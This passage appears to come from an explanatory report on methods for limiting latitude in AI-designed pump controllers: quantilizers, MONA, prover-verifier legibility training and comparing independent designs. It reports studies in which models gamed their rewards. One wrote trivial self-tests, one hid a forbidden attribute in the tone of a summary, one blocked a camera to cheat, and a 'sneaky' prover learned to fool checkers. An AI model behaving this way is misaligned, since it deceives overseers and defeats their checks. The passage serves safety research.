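*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates what more selection can do with a small example in which a generator has three possible outputs.

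| Output | How often the generator produces it | Chance that it is acceptable | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 90% | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 60% | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 40% | 0.64 |

The score ranks the two common outputs correctly, but it gives the highest score to the rare third output, which is the worst of the three. Applying best-of-n sampling to these numbers gives the following results.

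| Outputs generated (n) | Chance of choosing the third | Chance that the choice is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 74% |
| 2 | 4% | 81% |
| 4 | 8% | 84% |
| 10 | 18% | 81% |
| 50 | 64% | 58% |
| 100 | 87% | 47% |

Choosing the best-scoring of four attempts can give a better design than making one attempt, while choosing from 50 can give a much worse one. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that for best-of-n and a family of similar methods, true quality changes direction at most once as the selection gets stronger. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. A single turning point is easy to find, and they provide an algorithm for doing so, but it needs some examples with both the score and the true quality. A company could therefore tune n, the number of attempts, in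 this way if it could measure the true quality of a sample of controllers, including the properties it normally ignores, but it couldn't do this for properties it had never thought of.

### Where the ordinary designs come from

A quantilizer is only as safe as the ordinary designs it samples from. Past controllers with long service records would be a good source, but there may be too few to sample from the top 1%, and they don't cover new kinds of device. A language model that has learned to imitate human engineers is a convenient substitute.

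Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, explain why an imitator isn't equivalent to the people it imitates. They study a penalty for departing too far from an imitating model, a safeguard they describe as closely related to quantilization. An imitator that reasons well about uncertainty can't rule out unusual behaviour in situations it has never seen, so it gives some probability to actions that the trusted people it imitates would never take. An optimizer can then exploit that probability.

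Suppose no engineer would ever hide a second password in the firmware, but an imitator given an unfamiliar order would do so 1 time in 10,000. A quantilizer that drew on the engineers' designs would never choose the hidden password, but one that picked from the top 0.1% of the imitator's designs could choose it up to 10% of the time.

More training data doesn't help much. Cohen and colleagues prove that after any unprecedented event that is simple to describe, some behaviour close to the imitator's earns almost the highest possible reward. The simplest event that hasn't yet happened becomes more complicated as the data grow, but extremely slowly. They also trained a language model using reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from the imitator, and the model exploited the imitator's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic.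 They suggest using an imitator that asks people for help when it is uncertain, but no practical version exists yet to test.

### Rewarding a step before its results are known

Developers can also change what the designer learns to do. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes changing how reinforcement learning gives credit. Ordinarily, a system earns credit for an action according to everything that follows it, so it can learn plans whose early steps are rewarded only later. Under MONA, each step earns credit only for its own reward, which can include an overseer's prediction of how useful the step will be. The system can still act with the future in mind, but only in ways that the overseer expects to work.

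Farquhar and colleagues tested this on a designer that influences its own acceptance tests. A language model received a programming problem in plain words and worked in two steps:

1. It wrote test cases, each with an input and the expected output. Another model rewarded it for tests that were valid and correct, but didn't check whether they covered the problem.
2. It wrote a program, and earned a reward for the number of its own tests that the program passed.

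Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model got credit in step 1 for what happened in step 2. It learned to write correct but very simple tests, which made the program easy to write. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. With MONA, the model received the same rewards but no credit in step 1 for what happened in step 2. Its measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on the thorough tests. The difference appeared across ten training runs of each method. The model was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is now old, and the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer to leave room for improvement in training.

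The approval must not depend on what actually happens afterward. In another experiment, a model summarized a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then decided from the summary. The task was designed so that knowing the nationality improved the score. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary, and MONA prevented this. When the researchers based approval of the summary on the decision a fixed model then made from it, the hidden signal returned.

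For pump controllers, MONA would remove the reward for locked chips in the vendor example, because later sales would no longer count. It is less strict than Bengio and colleagues' condition, which also forbids rewards based on predicted consequences. MONA can't correct a fault that is rewarded within a single step. In the coding experiment, the model could have written a program that listed the expected answers to its own tests. A controller delivered whole is one large step, so the overseer would need to divide the work into pieces small enough to judge, much as Drexler's design service does. Even then, MONA would share the weaknesses of training on human approval, because it rewards pieces that look useful and ignores features the overseer never considers.

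MONA's main drawback is that it loses good ideas the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with the help of a move that experts first thought was a blunder. An overseer who shared the experts' view would not have rewarded that move. A processor layout that worked well for reasons no engineer could predict would also go unrewarded. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because they thought developers could still detect and correct most failures. They suggested considering it earlier where even rare disguised failures would be intolerable.

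People can't judge every step of every design, so a practical version might need a trained model as overseer. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried this in a small simulated world from the original paper, where a program should push one box into a hole but can earn more by blocking a camera and pushing in two. In the original results, ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of cases, while with MONA and a perfect overseer the program never cheated and did the intended task in 99.9%. With Heath's best trained overseer, the program also never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained the program for 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original, so it may have learned too little to do the task or to cheat.

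### Designs that people can check

Another training method aims to produce work that reviewers can follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) train two kinds of model against each other. A small verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A prover writes the solutions and is rewarded either for correct ones that the verifier accepts (the "helpful" role) or for incorrect ones that fool it (the "sneaky" role). Training alternates between the verifier and the prover, so the verifier learns to resist the sneaky prover's tricks and the helpful prover learns to write solutions that the verifier can check.

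In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, the helpful prover became more accurate during training and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although only the small model had served as a checker in training, but they became worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The process that makes honest work clearer therefore also produces a model that is good at misleading people, and the result for the helpful prover would do little to reassure an approver who couldn't tell which prover had supplied the design.

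Giving a prover no reward for correct solutions that the verifier can't follow probably makes it less accurate than rewarding correctness alone, because it discourages difficult methods even when they work best. Similarly, a controller with an easily readable control loop might use a little more power than one with an obscure loop.

Kirchner and colleagues' training also needs a way to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and nobody has one for most unmeasured properties. The training could make firmware easier to read, which would help with later changes and might reveal an unrequested network connection. A missing second sensor is harder to notice because no line of code shows it. To reveal the omission, the designer would have to list its assumptions, such as "the sensor never fails", and training would have to reward complete lists as well as clear ones.

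### Comparing several designers

An approver can learn which questions to ask by comparing independent designs. If the water company had received controllers A and B together, it would have seen that they differ in their sensors, chips, services and interfaces, and could have decided which it wanted.

Suppose several designers choose independently between two options, each with the same probability of picking the more common one. The table gives the chance that their designs differ on that choice, so that comparing the designs would reveal it.

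| Share of designers who pick the commoner option | Two designs | Three designs | Five designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 94% |
| 90% | 18% | 27% | 41% |
| 99% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Comparing designs therefore shows the choices on which designers disagree, but not the habits they share. Five attempts by one language model may all be in the bottom row, because such models fill in vague requests so consistently. Models from different developers would be a better source, but they learn from much of the same human writing. A single designer with an unusual aim would be easier to catch. For example, a hidden radio in one controller out of five would stand out, unless the other designers shared the aim.

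The company can run all five controllers through the same unusual situations and look for disagreements. This is better than reading the five sets of firmware side by side, which would be tedious and would mostly turn up trivial differences such as variable names. If the sensor goes dead and two controllers stop while three keep pumping, somebody should find out why. The company doesn't need to know the right answer beforehand. Carlini's agents used GCC in a similar way to find faults in their compiler.

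Extra designs are becoming easier to produce as AI systems get faster, but they show the approver only that other options exist. Someone still has to judge the differences and work out which design is better.

### Four untested properties of the pump controller

The methods affect controller B's four untested properties differently.

| Method | Changing the firmware later | When the sensor fails | Outside services | Remote interface | Latitude that remains |
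|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test for each property | partly settled | settled for the failures tried | mostly settled | settled for the commands tried | properties nobody listed |
| Formal proof | open | settled if specified | settled if specified | settled if specified | anything the specification omits |
| Innocuity | open unless it affects safety | left to Intent | settled if losing the service is a hazard | settled if the assessor considers intruders | extras that don't affect safety |
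| Quantilizer | as in the top ordinary designs | a common safeguard may vanish | as in the top ordinary designs | rare dangers stay fairly rare | whatever varies among those designs |
| MONA | no reward for locking in customers | depends on the overseer | no reward for later income | no reward for later access | whatever the overseer doesn't judge |
| Legibility training | easier to read | easy to miss | easier to notice | easier to notice | nearly all of it, in plainer view |
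| Independent designers | revealed if they differ | revealed if they differ | revealed if they differ | revealed if they differ | shared habits |

The locked chip is the hardest to deal with. It harms nobody directly, a specification of the pump's behaviour doesn't cover it, and it may be common among ordinary controllers. The most direct remedy is an acceptance test in which the company asks an engineer who has never seen the controller to make a specified change, such as lowering the pressure at night, within a day. The *Echoes of AI* trial measured maintainability in much the same way. A locked chip would fail this test, but the test takes up an engineer's time and covers only the kind of change the company tried.

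The latitude left by the open interface is the easiest to narrow, because several inexpensive methods work on it and their weaknesses differ. The company can forbid all commands except start, stop and read the pressure. An assessor can look for other extra features that might affect safety, and a relief valve limits the damage if something gets past both the rule and the assessor.

Tests, specifications, safety assessments and overseers can catch the missing second sensor only if somebody thinks about sensor failure. Comparing independent designs is the main exception, because if one designer thought of it, that design can alert the company to what the others left out.

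No single company can see the danger in the choice of cloud service, because it comes from a thousand controllers using the same one. A quantilizer that sampled from real controllers would roughly reproduce the market's mix of services, provided that the service didn't affect the score. If it sampled from one language model's designs, most of the thousand controllers would probably use the service most common in those designs. Somebody would have to count the services across customers to notice, and the AI system's developer is in the best position to do so.
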